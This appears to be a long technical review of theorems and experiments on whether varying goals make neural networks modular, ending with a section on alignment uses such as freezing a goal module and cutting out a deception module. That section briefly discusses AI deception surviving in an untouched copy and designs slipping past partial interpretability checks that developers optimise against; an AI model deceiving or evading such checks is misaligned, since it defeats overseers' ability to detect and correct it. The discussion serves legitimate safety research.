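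| Kind of system | Systems in general | Shared features, with a linear output layer for each task | Network whose weights are sums of modules | Linear network with non-negative activity |
| What limits recoding | A search that favours few connections | Few features per task | Limited size and a nonlinear step | Energy cost and non-negative activity |
| Conclusion | A part for each thing that changes | A feature for each factor | The teacher's modules, up to a linear mixture | At most one variable per unit |
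| Covers the search | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the theorems uses the order of the tasks, so the proofs would be the same if the learners met all the tasks at once. This agrees with the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, where fast switching between goals leads to the same matrix as training on all of them together. It suggests that the variety of goals identifies the parts, and that change over time matters only if it makes a search more likely to find them or carries information that the set of goals lacks, as in the example with x + y and x − y.

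The theorems also show that sampling goals randomly helps but isn't enough. Varying the proportions freely prevents a system from tuning itself to a short list of goals, but it can't make up for a factor that always appears alongside another. This defect could occur in a large random set of goals and be absent from a set in which the same goals recur.

All three results describe solutions that are perfect or that minimize some criterion, and a proof of the conjecture would have to show that evolution or gradient descent finds them. The restrictions on recoding also need a source. Dorrell's energy penalty has an obvious one in biology, but nothing in ordinary training forces a network to use the minimum number of features on each task, or gives it exactly as many units as the process that generated its data.

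### Extensions since 2025

Recent theory moves from sums of modules to hierarchies of concepts. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) studies when a model can handle a combination it has never seen, such as a peacock eating rice. The model must have learned the relevant low-level module from another example, such as a chicken eating rice, which works because the two birds share a component, the beak. Transfer is easier when each concept depends directly on few others, since fewer things then have to match between the old example and the new one. This result again relies on sparsity, but here sparsity is a property of the world that generates the data, not of the learner.

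*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies the same approach to reasoning by language models. It assumes that a hierarchy of skills, with rules for passing information between them, generates the training examples. An informal theorem gives sufficient conditions for the distribution of examples to determine these modules, up to relabelling. But these modules belong to the process that generates the data. A network can reproduce the distribution exactly and still store the skills in an entangled form, as the rotated network does with the two numbers it copies, so a conclusion about the network's internal structure needs a further premise.

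In an experiment in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), the network's wiring supplied such a premise. Networks were trained to learn functions of the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)], where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ each take one number. Those with a separate block for each input generalised far outside their training range, while fully connected ones did not. When the target was a Gaussian bump, which depends on x₁² + x₂², the blocks learned x₁² and x₂² up to a shift and a scale. For example, blocks that compute 3x₁² + 2 and 3x₂² − 1 work as well as x₁² and x₂², since the final step can undo the difference. The experimenters built in the separate blocks, reasoning that evolution or earlier training with a suitable penalty could have produced them.

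Slots for modules did not help in *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), which used a hypernetwork to generate a specialist network for each of 14 transformations of one-dimensional puzzles. When the specialists had to combine transformations that the hypernetwork had learned separately, they almost never produced exactly correct answers. Schug and colleagues' theorem may partly explain this, since modules that never appear together in training need not fit together afterwards. But the theorem covers sums of weights, and combining two puzzle transformations may require something else. Exact solutions were more common when the hypernetwork had to infer a single, entirely withheld transformation from examples.

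## Theorems that derive internal structure from performance

The identifiability theorems assume a particular kind of network and restrict how it can recode its features. Another line of work, closer to Wentworth's original programme, derives what an agent must represent from how well it performs over many goals or environments, without assuming anything about what is inside it.

Any property that follows from behaviour alone must hold for the rotated network as well as the modular one. Theorems that derive structure from performance can therefore prove the strongest of the five kinds of claim, the one about every competent system, only for properties that recoding preserves.

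### World models recovered from behaviour

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this is much weaker than how people often read the theorem, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. A regulator that always does the same thing also responds to each state in a fixed way.

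Richens and Everitt's own theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. The environment can shift, as it does for a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new drug. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. They prove that, for almost all such tasks, the best decisions under a large set of shifts are enough to work out how the variables that affect the payoff cause one another, and with what probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the model recovered from them is slightly wrong, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

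The proof uses the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, and rain naturally falls on an unknown share p of days. If someone makes it rain on a randomly chosen share r of days, the best bet switches from "dry" to "rain" when r + (1 − r)p = ½. An experimenter who sees the agent switch at r = 0.375 can work out that p = 0.2.

This result requires the agent to cope with shifts in every variable, and it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the shifts with goals and let the agent act over time. Each action moves the environment from one state to another with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least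 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An experimenter who gives the agent suitable goals and watches its choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound is 0.1 for a perfect agent and about 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

The experimenter learns P by offering choices. For example, a robot might have to try a stuck drawer ten times and commit beforehand to either "at most k successes" or "more than k". If each try has a 30% chance of success, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 2 or less and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the success rate is about 3 in 10.

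Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all one-step goals but whose choices reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. They also tested their method for recovering these probabilities from an agent's choices on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals at every goal depth, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

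Richens and colleagues note that their theorem establishes only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model of the world. It leaves open whether the agent uses that model, for instance to plan. The recovery procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when an AI system's weights are private. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish an agent with a separate world model from one that spreads the same knowledge over all its parts, or from an enormous lookup table.

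Two extensions from 2026 have the same limit. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that has n possible states and m available actions and always takes the same action in the same state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With three states and two actions, for example, there are eight policies, each optimal in an eighth of the environments, so learning the optimal one gives 3 bits. A table listing one action for each state also takes n log₂ m bits, so it holds all the information the theorem requires. Harwood and colleagues accordingly make no claim about the form of an internal model.

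*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the recovery result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The result holds even if all states look alike to the agent. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals referring to the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. We can therefore infer different things about an agent from its performance depending on what its goals refer to.

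### Turning predictions into bets

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to the matching conjecture than the other papers, because one of its corollaries is explicitly about modularity. Nayebi presents the results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. They require low regret only on average over a specified set of tests, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem requires a regret bound for every goal. Nayebi also contrasts them with earlier work on recovering explicit models in fully observed settings, including Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues' *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026).

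The central theorems are about agents that see only part of their environment. An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. A test is a fixed sequence of actions and an event that may follow, such as "push the door, and it opens". The agent bets on whether the event will happen, the environment then carries out the actions, and the agent wins if its bet was right.

Let p be the probability of the event given the history, and let the margin m be the distance between p and ½. The best bet wins with probability ½ + m. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of this winning probability that the agent loses, and proves that

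regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. If p = 0.75, the margin is 0.25 and the factor after w is ⅔. An agent that makes the worse bet a tenth of the time wins 70% of the time instead of 75%, so its regret is about 0.067, or a tenth of ⅔.

The factor grows with the margin. On all tests with a margin of at least γ, the agent therefore makes the worse bet with probability at most regret / c(γ), where

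c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

Low regret thus requires the agent to choose correctly in clear cases, but it constrains the agent's choices little when the odds are nearly even.

Even perfect bets leave much of the agent's knowledge undetermined. Nayebi describes two environments with a hidden switch that the agent cannot affect. If the switch is off with probability 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other, the best bet on every test is the same in both, so the bets do not reveal which probability the agent has learned. To recover this probability, the experimenter can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an average regret of 0.01, the agent's choices determine the probability to within a root-mean-square error of 0.15.

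The assumption of low regret on these bets is strong. Evolution or training might select a system for navigation without testing its predictions about doors, and low regret at navigation does not bound its regret on such bets. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Anyone applying the theorems must therefore show that the selection process included the relevant tests, or something equivalent to them.

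### What an agent's memory must keep apart

Nayebi treats an agent's memory, M, as whatever the agent retains of its history when it bets. Two histories with the same M lead to the same bets. The question is which histories can share the same M without hurting the agent's performance too much.

Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door. In one history it saw someone unlock the door, and in the other it saw someone lock it. Its last observation is the same in both, but pushing opens the door with probability 0.75 in the first history and 0.25 in the second. If the robot's memory is also the same in both, it bets "opens" with the same probability q. It then makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q in the first history and q in the second. Averaged over the two histories, it makes the worse bet half the time whatever q is, so its average regret is c(0.25)/2, or one third.

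The memory theorem applies this argument to randomly chosen pairs of histories that end with the same observation. Call it a bad merge if a pair has the same M, but the test drawn for it has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. The theorem is

average regret ≥ (probability of a bad merge) × c(γ)/2

The modularity result, Corollary 3, divides the tests into blocks, for instance tests about doors and tests about lamps. If block i makes up a share pᵢ of all the tests, then for every block

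probability of a bad merge on a test from block i ≤ 2 × (average regret) / (pᵢ × c(γ))

For example, suppose the margin is 0.25, the average regret is 0.01 and the block's share is one half. The block's own average regret is then at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which is its value if all the regret comes from this block. Since c(0.25) = ⅔, the memory theorem limits bad merges to 0.02 × 2/⅔ = 0.06.

| Margin γ | Block's share of tests | Average regret | Limit on bad merges |
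|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.22 |

At a margin of 0.25 and a regret of 0.01, the limit reaches 1 when a block makes up 3% of the tests, so the corollary implies nothing about rarer blocks. An agent can fail completely at a rare sub-problem and still have low average regret.

The 0.06 limits how often a merged pair of histories comes up together with a test that separates the pair, which is not quite the share of histories that the agent wrongly merges. If only a tenth of the block's tests separate each pair, the agent could merge up to 60% of the pairs.

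### What "informational modularity" establishes

Nayebi calls this result "informational modularity". In his discussion section, he also lists modular decomposition among the consequences of task demands and predicts that "modular specialization" should emerge across architectures. The proof in the appendix does not support this stronger reading, because it applies the memory theorem to each block with the same undivided memory M and never assigns parts of M to different blocks.

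The blocks don't have to reflect any structure in the world either. The proof requires only that the blocks together make up the full set of tests. We could assign each test about doors or lamps to one of two blocks by tossing a coin, and the same inequality would hold for both. If the corollary implied a separate module for each block, it would also imply modules for these random blocks.

A scrambled memory shows the gap directly. Suppose the robot has to remember three independent facts about things it can no longer see: whether the door is locked, whether a lamp is on and whether a cart is charged. Its memory has three cells, each of which holds a yes or a no. A modular robot stores one fact in each cell. Another robot uses this code:

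- Cell 1 is yes if exactly one of "door locked" and "lamp on" is true.
- Cell 2 is yes if exactly one of "lamp on" and "cart charged" is true.
- Cell 3 is yes if an odd number of the three facts are true.

No cell stores any one fact by itself, but the robot can still work out all three. For instance, the door is locked exactly when cells 2 and 3 differ. Both memories have a different state for each of the eight combinations of facts, so neither causes bad merges and both allow the same bets.

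The same is true of any invertible recoding of any memory. The recoded memory merges exactly the same histories as the original, and a policy that first undoes the recoding makes the same bets, so both sides of the inequality are unchanged. A robot that remembered a full transcript of its history in any format would also satisfy the corollary, since it would merge no histories.

Another corollary concerns regimes, hidden conditions that change which bet is right. If two histories end alike but belong to different regimes, and a bet with a clear right answer has opposite answers in the two, an agent with low enough regret must usually remember the histories differently. Nayebi interprets this as pressure towards persistent internal variables that track the regime, and compares them to emotions. Here too, the proof shows only that the two memories differ somewhere, and the difference need not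 be in a separate variable.

### When two agents' memories must agree

Corollary 5 is about how similar two agents' memories must be. For each history, Nayebi labels every test "yes" if the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is at most ½ − γ, and "undecided" otherwise. The list of labels is the history's decision profile. The corollary concludes that two agents' memories are invertible recodings of each other, so that anyone who knows one memory can work out the other. It has three assumptions:

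- Both agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests.
- Each memory is minimal, meaning that it merges any two histories with the same decision profile.
- Whenever two histories have different profiles, some of the tests separate them with clear bets in opposite directions.

The result depends on both low regret and minimality. Low regret implies that the memory keeps at least the distinctions in the decision profile, and minimality means that it keeps no others. Performance does not imply minimality, because the robot with a full transcript has no regret and a memory far from minimal. Minimality would have to come from something else, such as a penalty on memory use.

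The assumption about opposite bets is also strong. With γ = 0.25, an event with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.5 after another gets the labels "yes" and "undecided". If the two histories differ only on tests like this one, their profiles differ but no test produces opposite bets, so the corollary doesn't apply.

Even with all three assumptions, the corollary permits one agent to be modular and the other entangled. The robot with one fact per cell and the robot with the scrambled code both have minimal memories, and each memory is an invertible recoding of the other. Nayebi cites a hypothesis that general learning pressures drive different AI systems towards a shared representation of reality. The corollary gives that idea some formal support by showing that two agents can be forced to remember the same things, but those agents need not have the same parts.

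### From kept distinctions to separate parts

A small change to Corollary 3 brings it closer to a result about modules. The proof only requires that the bets on a block's tests depend on the history through M, so we can replace M with the cells that the agent reads when it takes those tests. These cells must then separate the histories that the block's tests distinguish, with the same numerical limit on bad merges. If the agent reads different cells for different blocks, each block has its own module.

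The missing assumption is thus that the blocks read separate cells. Assuming this directly would build in the modules, so a selection theorem would have to derive it from something else. A natural candidate is a penalty on each connection between a cell and a block, similar to the sparsity conditions in the identifiability theorems.

| | One fact per cell | Scrambled cells | One large cell |
|---|---|---|---|
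| What the memory holds | Door, lamp and cart in separate yes-or-no cells | The code described above | One of eight values, one for each combination of facts |
| Bad merges | None | None | None |
| Cells that door tests must read | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cells that lamp tests must read | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cells that cart tests must read | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total connections | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Minimizing connections rules out the scrambled memory, but a single large cell that stores everything needs no more connections than the modular memory, so a second assumption must limit how much each cell can hold. If each cell holds only a yes or a no, and all eight combinations of facts occur, the two assumptions are enough in this example. Perfect bets on the three blocks require at least one connection per block, so the memory with the fewest connections has exactly three. Each block then reads one cell, and that cell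 must determine the block's fact. Since one yes-or-no cell can't determine two independent facts, the three blocks must read three different cells.

Under these assumptions, how we divide the tests also matters. If we assign tests to blocks by coin toss, each block will normally contain tests about all three facts, so the agent will have to read all three cells for each block. No memory then has a separate part for each block.

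This argument identifies the memory with the fewest connections among those that allow perfect bets. It does not show that evolution or training would find that memory, and an agent that tolerates some regret might save a connection by ignoring a rare block. Nayebi's theorems avoid the question of search because they apply to every agent with low regret, however it arose. Adding a penalty on connections gives up that generality, because an agent can bet perfectly with more connections than it needs.

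Neither version involves varying goals. Nayebi measures regret over a fixed mixture of tests, for a memory that is already in place. To cover the conjecture's mechanism, a theorem would have to include the regret an agent accumulates while adapting to each change. It would also need the premise, from the argument about adaptation speed, that a search takes longer when it has more parameters to adjust.

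## From the conjecture to AI systems that can be read in parts

Alignment researchers took up the matching conjecture because modular AI systems might be easier to understand and correct. According to *Modularity*, an overview page on the discussion site LessWrong, the more modular a system is, the more likely people are to be able to understand its cognition through high-level abstractions. Someone who could find the part of an AI system that holds its goals might be able to check those goals, correct them or keep them from changing.

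### Plans for a goal module

Wentworth wanted to get from modules to agents. He describes an agent as something that takes a model of each action's consequences and returns an action. A traditional chess program has this form. It stores the rules of the game and a formula for the value of a position separately, and its search uses both.

He also repeats an informal argument for expecting training to produce such a search. Picking one strategy out of 1,024 takes ten choices that each halve the options. Training can make some of those choices, but a choice fixed in training has to suit every situation the system will meet, while a choice the system makes on the spot can use what it has just observed. If a delivery robot's best route depends on which roads are closed that morning, it is better to let the robot choose the route. This is a reason for a system to search, but the search could still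 be spread through the whole system. Wentworth hoped that theorems about modularity would fill this gap in the argument.

The 2022 AI Safety Camp team suggested training a reinforcement learner to navigate a small two-dimensional world, changing its objective during training but always requiring the same navigation skills, perhaps with a connection cost as well. If the conjecture holds, the agent should develop one part for navigation and another for the objective, so that only the second part has to change when the objective does. The team also considered keeping the objective fixed and varying what the agent must do to achieve it. They described all this as a vague idea, many months away.

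The reverse, varying the obstacles while keeping the objective fixed, looks less promising because the conjecture predicts separate parts for things that change. If the objective is always to reach the north-east corner, the agent can build that direction into its steering, and varying the obstacles creates no pressure to store the corner separately.

The original version tests the conjecture only if the agent doesn't receive its objective as an input and so has to change its weights after every switch. An agent that receives its objective has one fixed goal, like the retina network with a ninth input.

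The team then sketched how a goal module might be used. Developers would start with a weak AI system that can't do much harm, find the parts that hold its goals, and freeze those parameters. They would then train the rest of the system to be far more capable, arranging the training so that using the frozen part always works better than developing new goals. The team asked whether this could work and answered, "We highly doubt it." They presented the plan as a story about why such research matters.

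Their doubt is reasonable. Wentworth expects the goals of evolved agents to refer to things in their models of the world, so the meaning of a goal module depends on the signals that reach it. Suppose a frozen module scores each plan by a signal that stands for the number of people helped. If further training changes the world model and the signal comes to stand for the number of people who say they were helped, the goal has changed even though the frozen weights have not. The sketch deals with this by assuming that training can reward the system for keeping its original goal, but developers who could reliably measure whether it had done so would already have solved much of the problem.

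### Removing parts and reusing knowledge

In October 2021 an alignment researcher proposed removing modules responsible for something unwanted, such as deception. Developers would look for the relevant section of the network, set its weights to zero, and retrain the rest to recover the lost performance. The proposal was inspired by the brain, where damage to one region can remove one ability and spare others. Developers would need to know only roughly where a type of thinking happens, without decoding individual thoughts. The researcher also suggested training agents to misbehave in limited ways, so that they would develop modules for misbehaviour that developers could then cut out, but called this highly speculative.

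In June 2022, Wentworth had a different use for selection theorems in mind. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have to redo much of their work whenever a new network or architecture appears. He hoped selection theorems would let them reuse their findings on new networks, as physicists reuse mechanics on new machines.

In his example, a researcher finds a circuit in one network that filters images in a certain way. The researcher runs a theorem "in reverse" to identify the feature of the training environment that led to the circuit, then runs it "forward" to work out what the same feature should produce in another network, and so what to look for there. Without such a theorem, the researcher would have to search for matching structures directly, and in general the time this takes grows too quickly with the size of the networks.

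Running a theorem in reverse takes more than Wentworth's description suggests. Even if a theorem shows that an environment produces a certain structure, that structure may have come from something else. Someone who finds separate left and right detectors in a retina network can't infer that its goals varied, because Clune and colleagues got the same detectors from a connection cost and a fixed goal. A reader also pointed out that the method requires a way to represent the environment's structure. Wentworth agreed that this takes a whole theory and said that was why he had started with abstraction.

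The identifiability theorems come closer to what he needs. If two networks both meet the conditions of Lachapelle and colleagues for the same tasks, their features are the same except for order and scale, so a label for a feature in one network also applies to the matching feature in the other.

### The chain of claims

The hope that varying goals will give us readable AI systems combines five claims:

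1. AI training varies its goals in a modular way.
2. This variation produces modules.
3. The modules match concepts that people use.
4. Researchers can find the modules.
5. Reading the modules tells people what the system will do.

Researchers can use a readable part of a trained network without knowing why it formed, so the claims about finding and reading modules don't depend on the claims about training. If the claims about training are true, researchers could also predict which parts they will find in a network that nobody has examined yet.

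### Does AI training vary its goals?

Developers train a language model mostly by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The scoring rule never changes, but each training step uses a different batch of text, and the 2022 team wondered whether this amounts to varying the goal. If 1% of the passages are in Welsh, a random batch of 1,000 contains about ten Welsh passages, usually between seven and 13, so the importance of Welsh varies by roughly 30% from step to step.

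However, these changes don't force the network to readapt. One network can handle both Welsh and English passages because the text indicates which language to continue in, whereas the two retina goals require opposite answers to the same image. Small training steps also average over many batches, and in Kashtan and colleagues' linear model, switching goals that fast gives the same result as training on all of them together. So next-token prediction is closer to a single fixed goal with very varied inputs.

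Reinforcement learning on many tasks looks more like the conjecture's setting, because each task has its own reward. But if the prompt states the task, the reward depends on the input, and one network can satisfy all the tasks at once. The goal changes only when the same response to the same prompt starts to earn a different reward, for instance if developers decide partway through training that answers should be shorter. A few such changes would be too infrequent to favor networks that adapt quickly, and a single network in training has no slower competitors.

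The claim is more plausible if we drop the requirement that tasks change over time. The identifiability theorems rely on the variety of the tasks, not their order, and text is full of problems that share sub-problems. For example, a recipe for six people, a bank statement and a computer program can all require addition. But the theorems also require a limit on how the network can spread each sub-problem over its parts, and ordinary training doesn't impose one.

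### Do shared sub-problems get shared parts?

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested how networks handle a sub-problem that occurs twice. They trained a network on a full task and froze its weights. They then trained a mask, which marks each weight to keep or delete, so that the network could do one part of the task with as few weights as possible. The remaining weights are the network's module for that part. This defines a module by its function, which avoids the problems of clustering a wiring diagram.

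In one experiment, the networks had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits). A single adder, used twice, could have computed both sums. To make this possible, the researchers gave a feedforward network one pair of numbers at a time. They also tested a recurrent network, which could do the sums one after the other.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | Recurrent: a + b | Recurrent: c + d |
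|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so the networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. When a network had to either add or multiply the same two numbers, it used partly different weights for each operation, particularly in its middle layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks specialise but don't reuse weights for the same operation, and that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are similar.

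Another of their experiments resembles modularly varying goals. The network learned a sequence of tasks, each with the pixels of handwritten digits scrambled in a different fixed way. A new first layer that undoes the scrambling is enough to move from one task to the next, so the change is modular under the 2022 definition. The researchers supplied a fresh first layer for every task and kept the earlier tasks' weights available for reuse. The network mostly did not reuse those weights and learned the digits again with free weights until these ran out. It reused much more in its later layers when the researchers started each new task with a strong bias towards the old weights.

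They suggest that reuse is hard because ordinary weights have to move a signal and transform it at once. To use one adder for both sums, the network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same code. Their networks are tiny compared with current language models, which are transformers and have a separate mechanism, attention, for moving information between positions. But a small transformer also failed a related test, in which it had to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The researchers trained networks on every kind of command, then kept only the weights needed for a subset in which "jump" appeared alone and other verbs appeared in combinations. The remaining weights did much worse on combinations with "jump", although the same rules govern them. The full networks had evidently relied on weights specific to certain combinations instead of applying one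 rule for "twice" to every verb, as a modular solution would.

So a family of tasks can share a sub-problem without the network having one part that handles it. The matching conjecture would be consistent with this if "correspond" allowed several parts per sub-problem, but Wentworth's transfer and the plan to remove modules would both become harder.

### How modular are trained networks?

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give the best-known evidence that ordinary training produces some modular structure. They examined six large image classifiers trained by other researchers and found each easier to divide into groups than nearly all of 100 copies with shuffled weights. Smaller classifiers of colour photographs were usually no easier to divide than their shuffled copies, except after training with dropout and then pruning, which deletes the weakest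 connections.

These comparisons establish that the structure isn't due to chance, but they don't measure how separate the groups are, which the n-cut does. If we pick a group at random and follow one of its connections, chosen with probability proportional to its strength, the probability that the connection leaves the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. For ten digit classifiers trained with dropout, pruned, and divided into four groups, the average n-cut was 1.84, so the probability is 46%, compared with 51% for their shuffled copies. All ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled copies, but on average nearly half of a group's connection strength still leads outside it.

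More recent models look similar. Golechha and colleagues divided a photo classifier's layer into two clusters and found that about 60% of its squared connection strength lay within the clusters, compared with 50% for a random division. Results for a small language model, Pythia-70m, were much the same. The clusters are too strongly connected to each other for anyone to study one and ignore the other.

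Filan and colleagues also tried to encourage modules through the task. They squeezed two digit images side by side into one picture. In one version, both images showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. In the other, the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and a 6 made a 3. The second task suits a network with one part for each image. Relative to shuffled copies, the networks trained on it were easier to divide than those trained on the first task, but their actual n-cuts were no lower. This is a small effect in the predicted direction, and it came from a fixed goal.

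For current language models, the evidence concerns a different kind of part: a piece that the model uses on only some inputs. The parameter decomposition that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied to a language model in 2026 doesn't require these pieces to be separate in the wiring. The pieces also need not match sub-problems, and the method doesn't depend on whether the training goals varied.

### Training for modules directly

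Developers don't have to wait for modules to appear, because they can add a pressure for them. This is the proponents' strongest evidence.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* induced modules in the networks of small agents that learn to move through a grid. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. Each unit had a position, and training penalised longer connections more. The algorithm also occasionally swapped the positions of units to shorten the connections. As the penalty rose, the networks separated into one module for each axis of movement, such as left–right and up–down.

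The researchers then tested what the modules did by overwriting their weights with −50, which in effect switches a module off. In a three-dimensional grid, switching off one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a flat grid with two keys, switching off another reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a version of the two-key network trained with a weaker penalty, the effects of switching off the two modules were less even, at 91% and 42%.

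| Networks | What the pressure achieved | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers, trained for a low n-cut and pruned | Share of connections leaving a group fell from 59% to 46% | Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6% |
| Navigation among moving obstacles, flat grid | A module for each axis | Success rate fell by 11.4% |
| Navigation among moving obstacles, three-dimensional grid | A module for each axis | Success rate fell by 12.5% |
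| Navigation to one of two keys | A module for each axis | Success rate fell by 0.8% |

The two-key task is the experiment closest to the 2022 team's proposal for a goal module. The agent had to reach whichever key was the target, using the same navigation skills for both, under a penalty on connections. It did not develop a separate part for the objective. Both navigation modules took the target's identity directly from the input, however strong the penalty. We should expect this when the agent is told its objective, because a single input shared by two modules is already a short description of the goal.

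Golechha and colleagues applied a similar pressure to larger networks, with a mixed result. They chose the members of each cluster arbitrarily and penalised connections between clusters. They compared the circuits of this network with those of an ordinary one. A circuit here is the set of connections that remain for a given image category after an algorithm removes every connection that doesn't contribute. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters. The penalty applied directly to only 1,024 of the clustered network's 271,424 parameters, so the reduction must come from a wider reorganisation. This is a gain, because smaller circuits are easier to study.

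The clusters did not specialise more, though. In the photo classifier, single clusters could identify some categories alone, such as trucks, but this was also true without the penalty. In Gemma, a language model that they trained on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised by type of question, and the clustered version performed worse. GPT-2 showed a slight division of labour. When at least one cluster could predict a word correctly alone, usually only one or two of the four could, whereas in the ordinary version three or four often could. But for 80% of the words, no single cluster in the clustered version could.

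Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that clustering reduces the number of features a layer can represent. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Confining each feature to one cluster rules out most of these directions. By the bound they use, 400 neurons have room for about 268,000 directions if we allow a fair amount of overlap (0.5 on the bound's scale), but four separate clusters of 100 have room for only about 91 in total. This matters little for a navigation agent with a handful of inputs but could matter much more for a language model that has to keep track of a great many concepts, so success with small agents is weak evidence that the same pressure would be tolerable in large models.

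### Whose concepts?

The navigation modules match human concepts well, since people also think of moving left and moving up as separate. But the grid's designers built those axes into the agent's inputs and actions. The match is less clear when nobody has supplied the categories.

Researchers can identify a module's function in a network and still be wrong about the concept it represents. Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that a photo classifier used only for airplanes. The network began to label airplanes as birds and ships, and they suggest that this is because the three categories share a blue background. Golechha and colleagues found the same grouping in their own classifier, where one cluster mainly recognised ships but also helped with airplanes and birds. They suggest that the cluster might respond to a pointed front, such as a nose or beak. The networks differ, so both explanations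 could be right, but neither team tested its own.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a well-trained network's concepts should mostly be ones people already have. Dorrell and colleagues' results suggest a complication, because their networks' units follow whichever variables range independently in the inputs. In a set of photographs where ships, birds and airplanes nearly all appear against blue, "blue background" may summarize the images better than any of the three.

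### Finding the parts

A mask can identify the weights behind a function only if the researcher has already thought of that function. Clustering doesn't need a list of functions, but clustering methods fit neural networks poorly. A standard algorithm cut the navigation modules into pieces because it handled the input layer badly. An adapted version found modules that were about 17% more isolated from one another and agreed about a third better with groups based on the units' activity.

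A reader of Wentworth's 2022 post proposed a simpler way to carry findings from one network to another. Researchers have made families of synthetic images that strongly activate particular units, such as detectors of boundaries between fine and coarse texture. One could show the same images to a new network and pick out the units that respond in the same pattern. This needs no theorem, and each unit has to be checked only once. Wentworth replied that the reader had already noticed most of the difficulties, such as the lack of similar test inputs for text. He added that the relevant information isn't always in single units and can lie in a direction across many neurons or in a simple component of a weight matrix.

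An agent may also need certain information without storing it in a part that one can find. Nayebi's corollary, for instance, establishes what a capable agent's memory must keep distinct, but not where in the memory those distinctions are stored.

### From parts to predictions

Reading a network's structure can reveal how it will fail. The navigation study also trained an agent to play the video game Pong, and its sparse network kept strong connections to the opponent's position. In training, the opponent always followed the ball, so the agent could infer the ball's position from the opponent's. An opponent with another strategy would have misled it. The researchers retrained the agent without that input, and it performed almost as well.

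The plan to remove modules also has some support. When the researchers switched off one module of an agent that had to avoid obstacles, the agent succeeded less often, but the share of its moves that ended in failure did not rise. The other modules kept making sensible decisions. In the three-dimensional grid, reversing the signs of a module's weights, so that it gave wrong signals, reduced the success rate by 73% on average, compared with 36% for switching a module off.

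The addition networks illustrate the main danger for such plans. Someone who removed the adder for a + b and saw that ability vanish might conclude that the network could no longer add, but it would still compute c + d correctly at least 94% of the time. Similarly, developers who removed a part responsible for deception in conversations might leave an independent copy that operates when the system writes code.

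When a reader suggested that a tool which checks some of an AI system's workings would still be useful, Wentworth replied that most of the value of interpretability for alignment comes from guaranteeing that nothing has been missed. A partial check fails once anyone optimises against it, and developers do this without meaning to if they keep trying designs until one shows no problems. Suppose a tool catches 90% of unsafe designs and never rejects a safe one. If half of all designs are unsafe, about 9% of those that pass are unsafe, but if 99% of all designs are unsafe, the figure rises to about 91%.

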